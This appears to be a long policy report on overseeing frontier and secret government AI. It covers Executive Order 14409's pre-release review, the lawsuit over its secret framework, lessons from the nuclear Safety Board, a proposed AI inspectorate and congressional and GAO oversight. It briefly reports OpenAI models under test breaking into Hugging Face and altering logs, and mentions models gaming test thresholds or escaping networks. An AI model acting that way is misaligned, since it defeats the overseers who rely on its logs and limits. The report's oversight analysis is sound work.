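In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic made such evaluators part of what it calls its commitment to pacing the frontier. KSL reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea of giving evaluators the same access as employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the wider call to slow down, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

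An evaluator stationed at the company can examine a model long before anyone plans to release it, which matters because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still under test. In terms of the calculation above, the danger is that the evaluator's errors become more like the insiders'. After two years of attending the same meetings and using the same software, she may miss the same problems. Bank regulators also station examiners inside large banks, and they move them every few years for this reason.

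These promises are voluntary, and a company can withdraw them. Amodei also named METR as a suitable evaluator. METR's record makes it a respectable choice, but he was proposing an evaluator for his own company.

A bill in the House of Representatives would create a system for accrediting AI auditors. Accreditation can keep out incompetent testers, but it does not by itself stop a developer from choosing a lenient accredited firm, so a legislative aide reading the bill should first check who assigns and pays the auditor. Like the Banks–Gillibrand bill, the House bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

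### The review under Executive Order 14409

The federal government runs its own review. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit software flaws far faster than people can. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a security measure from an administration that still refuses to burden AI with regulation.

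Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes a voluntary scheme in which developers submit their models for evaluation. Agencies including the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA write classified tests of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides whether a model passes the threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early use of it to strengthen their defences. According to the article, the order contains no criteria for choosing these partners.

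The order does not let the government block a release. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* points out that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could run the review alongside other preparations without delaying a launch. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he also wrote that the review should cover only models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not every new version.

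Thirty days may be enough to run a fixed set of hacking tests. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic, but it was investigating a much broader question. The review's timing is a bigger problem than its length. If the review never delays a launch, officials will tend to report problems after the company has scheduled the announcement, and they can only ask it to wait.

The review also covers only a narrow part of safety. Officials are looking for models that are too capable at hacking, so they would have no reason to look further at a model that hacks badly and misreads intercepted phone calls. The review also comes too late for accidents during development, a problem METR raised in January 2025 when it argued that models can be dangerous before public deployment. It covers companies' models, while NSPM-11 covers the testing of models that an agency trains or retrains for secret work.

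### The lawsuit over the framework

The order gave officials 60 days to write the detailed framework. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, but CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose government also tests American models.

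Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued on 1 September over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The defendants were two White House offices, for cyber policy and for science, and the Treasury and Commerce departments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains why the group went to court.

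By mid-September the White House science office had handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn almost nothing from them except that two senior officials had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request covering the framework's text, the terms for companies that join a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements.

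On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, saying it could not release any part of them. They included a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite the September agreement. As of early December, the framework does not seem to have been made public.

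The government relied on three exemptions in the Act, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberation. The classification claim is odd because, when TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework* covered the lawsuit in September, a White House spokesperson was defending the secrecy by saying that the government need not broadcast something merely because it is unclassified. Parts of the document may have been classified all along, or officials may have classified them later. The 2009 classification order allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of an agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official. A judge or a congressional committee could ask for the date of classification and the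 name of the official responsible.

The exemption for deliberation is also a poor fit for a finished document, because it protects drafts and advice so that officials can argue freely before they decide. The White House told Semafor that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least two of the companies under review probably know more about the rules than Congress does.

### How much of the test to hide

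The government has a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. Before criticising the order, Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that an adversary who had the tests could work out which attacks American agencies can and cannot detect. Secrecy also makes the threshold harder to game, just as unpredictable cutoffs made OSHA's inspection list harder to game. A developer that knew the NSA's exact threshold could train its model to score slightly below it.

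A column in Semafor defends keeping the tests secret, arguing that the government has little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the real purpose of the tests is to show officials early what new models can do in attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. The columnist concedes, though, that nobody accepts secret tests for medicines or cars.

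These arguments apply to the test questions, the threshold and the scores, but not to the procedure: what a company must hand over, how officials choose the trusted partners, and what they do when a model does badly. An enemy gains almost nothing from knowing the procedure. As TecnoAndroid points out, outsiders who do not know it cannot tell after an accident whether the reviewers missed the fault, used old tests or never saw the model. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role.

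Choosing partners in secret carries a different risk. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the process could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The administration had already tried to keep defence contractors from using Anthropic's products. A company in that position may feel unable to decline a voluntary review.

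The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal by Mingyan Liu, focuses on the NSA. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. The NSA also has its own interests here, because it breaks into foreign computer systems and a model that finds new software flaws is useful to it.

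Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These are private non-profit or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Agencies would still make the final decision, and the standards agency NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

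The idea is sensible and quick to carry out, since the contracts already exist. It would make the assessors independent of the AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which sponsors most of these centres. The NSA sponsors one that Liu names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre would probably tend to make the same mistakes as the NSA. The arrangement would be a clear improvement for testing a company's model, but if the Pentagon had built or retrained the model, the assessor would be working for its owner.

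### Government testing bodies

The United States and Britain both have civilian bodies that test AI models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. TecnoAndroid reports that its staff test unreleased models with the safeguards reduced or removed, to find capabilities that the safeguards might otherwise hide. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the science ministry, and METR lists it as a partner.

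Both institutes depend on developers' consent, and neither can stop a release. But they have shown that governments can publish this sort of work. In late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports that included results on hacking tasks. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the results were less useful to attackers, but outsiders would still learn much more from a similar report with the dangerous details removed than from 132 blank pages.

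The Pentagon has had an independent weapons tester since 1983, when Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) after complaints that the armed services were buying weapons that failed in realistic conditions. The director approves the test plans for major weapons and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. By law, a major weapons programme may not go beyond its first small production run until Congress has received the director's report. The Pentagon may still buy a weapon after a damning report, but Congress has the chance to object first.

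Testing by DOT&E suits a secret programme better than anything the AI companies have agreed to, because its staff can examine classified systems and do not work for the people who buy them, and the office publishes an unclassified report every year.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office cut from 94 staff to 46, saying a review had found redundant work that the law did not require. GAO counted more than 300 AI projects in the Pentagon. If all 46 people worked only on those, they would have six or seven each, but they also have ships, aircraft and missiles to test.

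The office's one binding power is also hard to apply to AI. A production run gives Congress a natural point at which to demand a report, but an agency can copy a language model to ten thousand users in an afternoon. The equivalent points for AI would be the first operational use and each retraining. If a supplier replaces its model four times a year and a full test takes three months, every report will describe a model that is about to be replaced. DOT&E could instead keep its own secret set of test cases, such as drone images whose contents it has verified on the ground, and run them on every new version in a day or two. It would have to keep the test cases from the supplier, who might otherwise train the model on the answers, and from the programme office, which would be tempted to pass them on.

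## Setting up an independent safety inspectorate with security clearance

The Pentagon's weapons testers mostly examine a system before troops depend on it, but a secret programme also needs checking once it is running. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has done this at the American nuclear weapons plants since 1989. The board employs engineers with security clearances and publishes many of its findings, but it cannot issue orders. For about three decades this arrangement was usually enough to get hazards repaired, though slowly. In 2026 the Department of Energy, which owns the plants, began shutting the board out. Designers of an inspectorate for secret AI can learn as much from how the department did this as from the board's successes.

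### How the Safety Board works

Congress created the board in 1988, after the department had lost much of the public's trust because of the Chernobyl accident and news of contamination at the weapons plants. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a Library of Congress history, describes a long argument about how strong to make it. Most legislators accepted the need for an outside body, but many feared that a full regulator would hold up weapons production in the name of safety, which they called "unilateral disarmament". Congress settled on expert advisers whose advice the energy secretary would find hard to ignore.

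The president appoints the board's five members for staggered five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, according to the board's *A General Description*. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject a formal recommendation from the board. After accepting one, the secretary has another 90 days to send a plan for carrying it out, according to the board's *About Board Recommendations*. A secretary who rejects a recommendation must tell Congress. All of this happens on the public record. The board can also subpoena witnesses, hold hearings and demand reports by a set date, but it cannot fine the department or close a building.

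The law forbids the board to publish classified information, so its public letters describe hazards without the secret details. A reader can learn, for example, that falling debris might set off a warhead, but not how the warhead works.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is small, with 106 staff and spending of $42.6 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). It has asked for 120 posts in 2027, 80 of them technical. Most of its technical staff have master's degrees, and many once worked in the Navy's nuclear programme. They cover about 100 facilities at ten sites, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The board does not oversee the Navy's reactor programme.

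Resident inspectors work full time at five of the sites. They wrote 249 weekly reports in fiscal 2025, according to Weapons Complex Monitor. Workers can also bring complaints to the board. One set of complaints led it to investigate how the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles warheads, checks the quality of its safety components, and in October 2025 the board identified 19 possible improvements.

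### What its advice achieved

According to Offenhauer, energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation the board made in its first twenty years. That is impressive for a body with no power of enforcement, but a secretary who accepts a recommendation only has to produce a plan and report on it. Members could also have avoided recommending anything a secretary was likely to refuse, to keep the record perfect. In 2019 the department rejected the board's recommendation to better protect workers at the Savannah River tritium plant in South Carolina.

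The Department of Energy reported that it cut the number of open board recommendations from 21 to 17 during 1995, and by the end of fiscal 2025 only two remained open. The plants may be safer, or the board may just do more of its work by letter now. The board's *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2025) lists 35 completed safety reviews and 22 technical letters that its staff prepared that year.

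Recommendation 94-1 is the best evidence that the board changed what the department did. When weapons production stopped abruptly in the late 1980s, it left plutonium in pipes, tanks and drums, in forms not meant for long storage. About 20,000 kilograms of separated plutonium were spread across the weapons complex without proper containers, and 2,100 tonnes of spent fuel were corroding in pools. Plastic packaging was decomposing and giving off hydrogen. One drum had exploded and contaminated two workers. Some department officials thought storage was simple, and the department did not at first agree that the problems were urgent.

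In May 1994 the board urged the department to convert the most dangerous material to stable forms within two to three years, and suggested bringing all the plutonium metal and oxide up to the storage standard within about eight years. The secretary accepted the recommendation in August and had an acceptable plan by February 1995. The work ran late, and in 2000 the board issued another recommendation on stabilising nuclear materials. It approved the department's plan for the later recommendation in 2006, twelve years after the first. Fletcher reported that the board closed the later recommendation after the department had met 47 of its 50 commitments.

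Recommendation 2019-1 concerned possible accidents at Pantex that the plant had identified but not adequately guarded against. The department replaced ceilings in rooms where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, so that debris was less likely to fall on one and set off an explosion. It also added controls to prevent accidental detonation of the conventional explosives. The board closed the recommendation in January 2025, more than five years after issuing it, but said that work on the B61 bomb still needed attention.

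The board can also pass lessons between secret sites. It found cast-iron fittings, which tend to break in earthquakes, in new fire sprinklers at Pantex, after finding a similar problem at Los Alamos in 2016. At the board's urging, the department warned the other sites. When the board then asked about buildings still being designed, the department found the same fittings in the plans for a plutonium plant at Savannah River, and the contractors removed them before any were installed.

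Advice works less well when the repair is expensive or the department is in no hurry. Officials have known since at least 1989 that geological faults run through the Nevada tunnels where scientists experiment with plutonium and high explosives. In 2024 the board complained that nobody had assessed whether the faults could move in an earthquake, and the department replied that it was developing plans to find out. By April 2026 it had taken no substantive action, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab*.

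### How the department shut the board out

The department first tried to limit the board's access in 2018, with an internal directive, Order 140.1, that let the department decide what the board needed to see. Congress responded in the defence act for 2020. The secretary may now turn away a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their work, but may not overrule the board on what it needs to do its job. This usefully departs from the normal need-to-know rule. The department replaced the order in June 2020.

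In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the Department of Energy had denied it nothing in the previous six months. A year later the board (2026) reported eight outright denials and listed another 17 items as overdue. Officials had dropped its staff from regular safety calls, cut off databases in Nevada and stopped sending weekly reports from a uranium plant. The board could not review the electrical testers used on warheads at Pantex because officials had also withheld the documents it needed.

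Much of this followed from a memorandum that two senior officials sent to the department's field managers on 10 March 2026. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached it to a letter of protest to the energy secretary, Chris Wright. The officials told managers to withhold draft safety rules, and to refer to headquarters any request that might exceed the board's authority before answering it.

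The two officials gave several reasons. They wrote that the board is an advisory body, while the secretary owns and operates the plants and must keep control of decisions, and that executive officials need to deliberate in private. They also noted that the law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's functions, and that not every building on a weapons site is a defence nuclear facility. Field staff had also complained that inspectors were asking for more than the law allowed.

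The board accepts that it is only an adviser and has no say over weapons design. But the department's argument about drafts is weak. The 2020 amendment forbids the board to publish deliberative information that the department gives it, which would be pointless if the department had no duty to hand any over. The provision that excludes weapons safety from the board's remit also gives the board access to any weapons information it needs for its work. The board has the better legal case, but it cannot force the department to comply, and by late July the department had not replied to its report.

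Meanwhile, the department was rewriting the rules the board is supposed to review. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Chronicles Concerns Regarding Lack of Access* (2026), by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, describes a project to re-examine up to 80 departmental orders and "remove barriers to execution". It reports that Wright agreed in January to drop the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. The Los Alamos laboratory raised its annual limit for workers from 1 rem to 5, which is the legal maximum and well above any recent dose in the Navy's reactor programme.

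NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had also secretly rewritten safety rules for the experimental reactors that companies are building under its authority. The board has no say over civilian reactors. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*, a ProPublica investigation, attributes the wider rush to the administration's wish for more electricity to power AI. The pressure at the weapons plants comes from a plan to make at least 80 plutonium cores a year.

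Some of these changes are arguably justified. Scientists disagree about whether very small doses of radiation do any harm, and reducing them further can be expensive. An outside expert who had read the drafts could have distinguished changes that cut pointless expense from those that cut protection, but the board never got to see many of the drafts.

### Empty seats and unpublished reports

The board needs three members to take formal decisions. It fell to two in January 2025 and to one on 18 October 2025, when its acting chairman's term ended. It can no longer issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. The departing chairman delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Some department officials then argued that they did not have to answer certain requests because the board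 had no quorum.

Part of the cause is the same 2020 defence act that protected the board's access. According to GAO's full report, the act stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired. A president can therefore disable the board by nominating nobody. President Trump had announced no nominations by July 2026, and the Los Alamos Study Group criticises the Biden administration for neglecting the seats as well. GAO also describes earlier years in which feuding members made the board less effective, although by 2025 the board had fully dealt with 36 of the 41 recommendations that outside reviewers had made about its management.

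In July 2026 the board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive content, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The board can only advise, so it depends on publicity, and the suspension may have weakened it as much as the empty seats did.

It did publish a one-page report on a plutonium fire that broke out at Savannah River on 28 October. Workers had been using a method they had tried only on far smaller quantities. The extinguisher released its chemicals into the room, exposing a worker, but failed to put out the fire, which burned for 45 minutes. La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* adds that some emergency crews had trouble getting through security because their badges lacked the right markings. That finding would help every secret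 site with a fire brigade without helping an enemy.

### Why nobody chose full licensing

Under a licensing system, the department would have needed an outside regulator's permission to run each plant, as power companies do. Congress rejected this in 1988 because it feared delay and expense, and many policymakers thought a regulator would handle the technical problems of nuclear weapons badly.

The question of outside regulation came up again between 1995 and 2000. An advisory committee recommended it in 1995, and the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, endorsed it the following year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then tested its methods at a few of the department's facilities. In 1999 a later secretary, Bill Richardson, dropped the plan, and the department argued that the benefits did not justify the cost and disruption. The Safety Board also opposed licensing, but it had a stake in the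 outcome because a new regulator might have replaced it.

Licensing gives a government a reason to keep its regulator staffed, an advantage that the argument about cost tends to leave out. Nobody can approve a new plant while a licensing body has no members, so a government in a hurry has to fill the seats. Existing plants carry on as before when the Safety Board is empty, and a department that dislikes scrutiny therefore gains from the vacancies.

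But a regulator with licensing powers can also lose its independence. Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in June 2025, and more than 400 people have left the agency since he took office, according to Grist. At a meeting that summer, an Energy Department lawyer told colleagues to assume that the commission would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

### A draft for secret AI

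No government has an AI equivalent of the Safety Board. The board completed a review of the Energy Department's use of AI in 2025, but its job is nuclear safety. The design below is therefore a proposal. It borrows the board's structure and is meant to fix the weaknesses that became clear in 2026.

| What went wrong at the Safety Board | What an AI inspectorate's law could provide |
|---|---|
| The department judged which requests were within the board's authority | The inspectorate decides; an agency may appeal to a cleared judge but must hand over the records meanwhile |
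| Officials withdrew access to drafts, databases and meetings | The law names each of these as a standing right |
| Seats stayed empty | Members serve until the Senate confirms a successor, and the chief inspector can act without a quorum |
| Publication stopped for a sensitivity review | The agency has ten days to classify specific passages in writing, after which the rest comes out |
| The department kept planning and did not act | A new version waits until the agency has answered the inspectors |

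The last provision, a limited form of licensing, would let inspectors hold a new or retrained model for up to 14 days before its first operational use. The defence secretary could override them in writing and would have to inform the armed services committees within three days. If the inspectorate had no staff to examine a model, every new version would need the secretary's signature. Commanders would object that they can't wait two weeks in a war, so the override has to be quick. Overrides could become routine, so the inspectorate should publish the number each year.

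Inspectors would start with a complete list of the agency's AI systems, including models that only recommend targets or summarise intercepts, and systems with too few users to count as "major" under the defence act for 2026. For each system, they would read the safety case, all test results including failed tests, the retraining history, any waivers, and reports of errors and near misses. They would also need logs that the model cannot alter, unlike those in the Hugging Face break-in.

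**Sampling.** Suppose a model summarises 40,000 intercepted phone calls a month, and the agency believes that 2 percent of the summaries are seriously wrong. An inspector picks 400 summaries at random, and linguists check them against the original recordings. If the agency is right, they should find about eight bad summaries. If they find 20, the true rate is probably between 3 and 8 percent, since the chance of finding 20 or more at a 2 percent error rate is below one in a thousand. At fifteen minutes a call, the check takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one linguist's time. The inspector has to draw the sample herself, because the agency could choose easy recordings.

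A sample of 400 summaries would probably miss rare errors. If one summary in 10,000 confused two people with the same name, the sample would have only a 4 percent chance of including such an error. Inspectors should therefore also check every summary that led to a strike or an arrest.

Inspectors would test each new version of a system on their own secret cases, and they would also test the people who use it. In an exercise, they could give officers 100 suggested targets, ten of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones the officers rejected. An officer with 12 seconds per target may approve nearly all 100. Before a war, an agency that relies on human judgement as its safeguard should know how many errors its officers catch.

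The Safety Board recruits specialists in fire protection, explosives and ventilation. An AI inspectorate would need people who have trained large models, statisticians and security testers, as well as linguists and image analysts who can recognise a wrong answer. Pay would be a problem, because the Safety Board's budget allows about $263,000 a post for salary and benefits, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more. Two-year secondments from universities and non-profit evaluators would help, and would also bring in people who don't share the programme's assumptions. The inspectorate would have to keep a pool of people who already have clearances, or each secondment could end before the clearance came through.

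The Safety Board plans to have 80 technical staff for about 100 facilities in 2027. At that ratio, the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects would need 240 technical staff. With support staff in the same proportion, the total would be 360, costing about $135 million a year. A cheaper inspectorate would check most projects' paperwork once a year and fully inspect only the systems whose mistakes could get people killed or imprisoned.

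The law should specify which events lead to a public finding, so that inspectors do not have to decide whether to embarrass senior officers. The inspectorate would publish a finding if an agency refused access for more than 14 days, used a model over the inspectors' written objection or missed a deadline for answering a recommendation. It would also publish one if an error rate exceeded the programme's own limit, or if a model caused a death or got out of its authorised network. Each finding would give the type of system, what went wrong and whether the agency had fixed it, but would leave out locations, exact thresholds and the inputs that made the model fail.

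### Where the nuclear model fits badly

The Safety Board's timetable is too slow for AI. The secretary can take 45 days to accept a recommendation and another 90 to write a plan, or 135 days in total. If a supplier replaces its model every three months, the model that prompted the recommendation will be replaced before the plan is written. Inspectors should use formal recommendations for practices that outlast any one version, such as how the agency tests retrained models or who reads the error logs. The 14-day hold is for faults in a particular model, which need an answer within days.

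Nuclear inspectors can also point to standards. When the Safety Board criticised the weapons laboratories in the 1990s, it could show that their practices fell short of those in the commercial nuclear industry. AI has no comparable standards yet, so an AI inspectorate would often be judging an agency against the agency's own targets. It would have to publish its reasoning wherever it could and expect to revise its judgements. An early mistake in a binding standard might do more harm than one in advice, which is a reason to make any hold the inspectorate can place on a model short and easy to override.

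Resident inspectors are also harder to place in an AI programme than in a plutonium building, because an agency can run copies of one model on thousands of computers. The best place for them is probably the office that approves updates and stores the logs, with regular visits to the units that use the model.

AI inspectors would have the large advantage of being able to repeat a failure safely, which nobody can do with the Savannah River fire. An inspector with a copy of the model and a complete log can rerun a failed request a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, to find out what made it fail. Rerunning requests this way works only if the agency keeps each retired version of the model, along with the documents and tools it was using at the time. Storing them costs little, but an agency that replaces its model every few months may not do it unless the law requires it.

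## Using legislators, auditors, courts and whistleblowers

Until some government sets up an AI inspectorate, checking secret AI programmes falls to legislatures, auditors and courts, which all long predate the technology. In the United States, Congress has by far the most power of the three but often understands the programmes least. Auditors understand more but can only make recommendations. Judges can give orders but rarely get to rule on a secret programme. All three depend to an uncomfortable degree on employees willing to report what they have seen.

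### What Congress can see and force

Members of Congress don't need a security clearance to receive classified information, and the armed services and intelligence committees hold closed briefings on programmes unknown to the press. But the agency usually chooses who speaks and what they present, and members cannot show the briefing materials to an outside expert.

Suppose officers tell a senator that a model for finding missile launchers correctly classifies 95 percent of images, whether or not they contain a launcher. If one image in a hundred contains one, then in 10,000 images the model will find 95 of the 100 launchers and raise 495 false alarms, so about five in six of its alerts will be wrong. A statistician would quickly ask about this, but the senator may not have one with the right clearance. Congress employed its own technical analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment, whose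 1991 study described the contamination at the weapons plants, until it stopped funding the office in 1995.

The Pentagon had to send Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to GAO figures in Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said AI could draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Some of those 200 hours were surely wasted, but an official who has to report who monitors a system must find out whether anyone does. Committees should therefore ask for material that AI cannot generate from old documents, such as raw test results or a named officer's signature.

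The defence act for 2026 added several duties on AI, which Basumallik and colleagues list with their dates.

| Due | What the Pentagon owes the defence committees |
|---|---|
| 16 June 2026 | An update on security standards for AI contractors |
| About 1 July 2026 | A briefing on the team that will write the framework for assessing models |
| 1 August 2026 | A briefing on isolated environments where staff can try out AI |
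| 31 January 2027 | A report from a steering committee of senior officials on policy for advanced AI, including AGI |

The January report is the most ambitious item and perhaps the most likely to disappoint. Congress gave the steering committee no staff or budget and required it to meet only quarterly. The committee was due to be created by 1 April, but by the end of June there was no public sign that it existed. Senator Banks had asked for a briefing on it in March, and Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one or two members of Congress could keep it going.

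If the Pentagon ignores a duty, Congress cannot send anyone to enforce it. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that the administration has already refused to follow some parts of the 2026 act or denied that Congress had the authority to pass them. In such cases Congress has to rely on hearings, its control of funding and, in the extreme case, impeachment. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a milder measure in the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027, which would restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

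Control of funding is the strongest of these tools because it works even when legislators do not understand the technology, but it can fail in a secret programme. In 2003 Congress cut off funds for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project to search large amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. The law allowed some of the project's technology to be kept for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified annex. Reporters later found that parts of the project had moved to the NSA, which most members who had voted to end it could not have known.

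Congress will soon have a similar choice about government-owned AI. The administration wanted $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It asked for the money through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that the White House budget director now accepts that this route is probably closed. If the request goes through ordinary spending bills instead, legislators could attach conditions, such as requiring a complete list of the models that run on the new machines.

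### After the November 2026 elections

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take over the committees on 3 January 2027. They will then be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help. They cannot override a presidential veto alone, because that takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate.

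Adam Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee and Jack Reed the Senate one. Smith has said Pentagon oversight will be his members' top priority, with more public testimony and a revived investigations subcommittee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Reed was one of three senators who wrote in September that agencies seemed to be putting rapid adoption of AI ahead of governing it.

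The new majority could still lose some of the expertise it needs. Chris Coons, who wrote much of the Senate's AI text with Reed, may leave the defence spending subcommittee to chair Foreign Relations. Don Bacon, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cyber and innovation, is retiring. A select committee on AI could hire and keep a few specialists with security clearances, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. House members have also formed an AI safety caucus that plans to assess incidents quickly and brief Congress on them, but it is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas.

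Congress has not finished the 2027 defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Greenberg Traurig and Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and House Republicans arranged to attach a disputed voting law to it. On 14 July, a Senate motion to start debate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Staff of the two armed services committees are negotiating a compromise, which Congress could pass in December.

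The Senate committee's draft contains the strongest rules on military AI that either chamber has advanced. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require autonomous weapons and related AI systems to have human supervision, a way to intervene or shut the system down, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The record-keeping rule would help an inspector most, because without records nobody can work out what the machine contributed to a bad strike.

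The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testers to confirm that the systems work, although the administration has proposed cutting their budget by two thirds. The House version mostly directs the Pentagon to update its own policy. Its section headings, listed by the House Armed Services Committee, include an AI incident reporting programme and a framework for deploying models rapidly. Both chambers want some record of incidents, so the reporting provision probably has the best chance of surviving the negotiations.

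If Congress has not passed the bill by 3 January, both versions expire and the committees start again. Supporters of strict rules might do better under Reed, whose own bill supplied most of the Senate text. But Republicans on the committee have already accepted that text and may not accept it again. Waiting could also delay the rules by a year, since defence acts usually pass in December.

### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

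In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies. Its nine members come from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. Since 2013 the committee has been able to require information from the agencies, but a minister can veto the release of sensitive material. The committee does not control the agencies' budgets.

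Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee must send its reports to the prime minister before publication. It submitted a report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the report was not published until July 2020, after a general election and a long delay in reappointing the committee. An American committee can hold up a programme's funding until it gets an answer, while the British one relies mainly on embarrassing ministers, who also control when its reports are published.

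### What GAO found at the Pentagon

GAO, which audits the government for Congress, can examine classified programmes and publishes much of what it finds. Its access is weaker at the intelligence agencies. It can normally sue for records that an agency withholds, but not if the president has designated the activity as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

A Senate committee asked in 2024 for a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. GAO published the review, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026, 25 months after the audit began. It surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten were the five armed services, two intelligence agencies, the commands for special operations and cyber warfare, and an agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction. The projects included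 automatic target recognition and AI agents.

Six of the ten officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not. The four are more worrying, even though some of the projects were at an early stage. It is hard to imagine a military AI system with no operational risk, so an office that has found none has probably not looked hard. Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four officials' projects had no requirements matching the department's tenets of responsible AI.

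The results were better on paper. All ten had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Respondents also described two problems specific to closed programmes. The Marine Corps could not use the department's responsible-AI tools on classified systems, where it would need them most, and the Air Force said that suppliers did not disclose enough about the data and algorithms behind their models.

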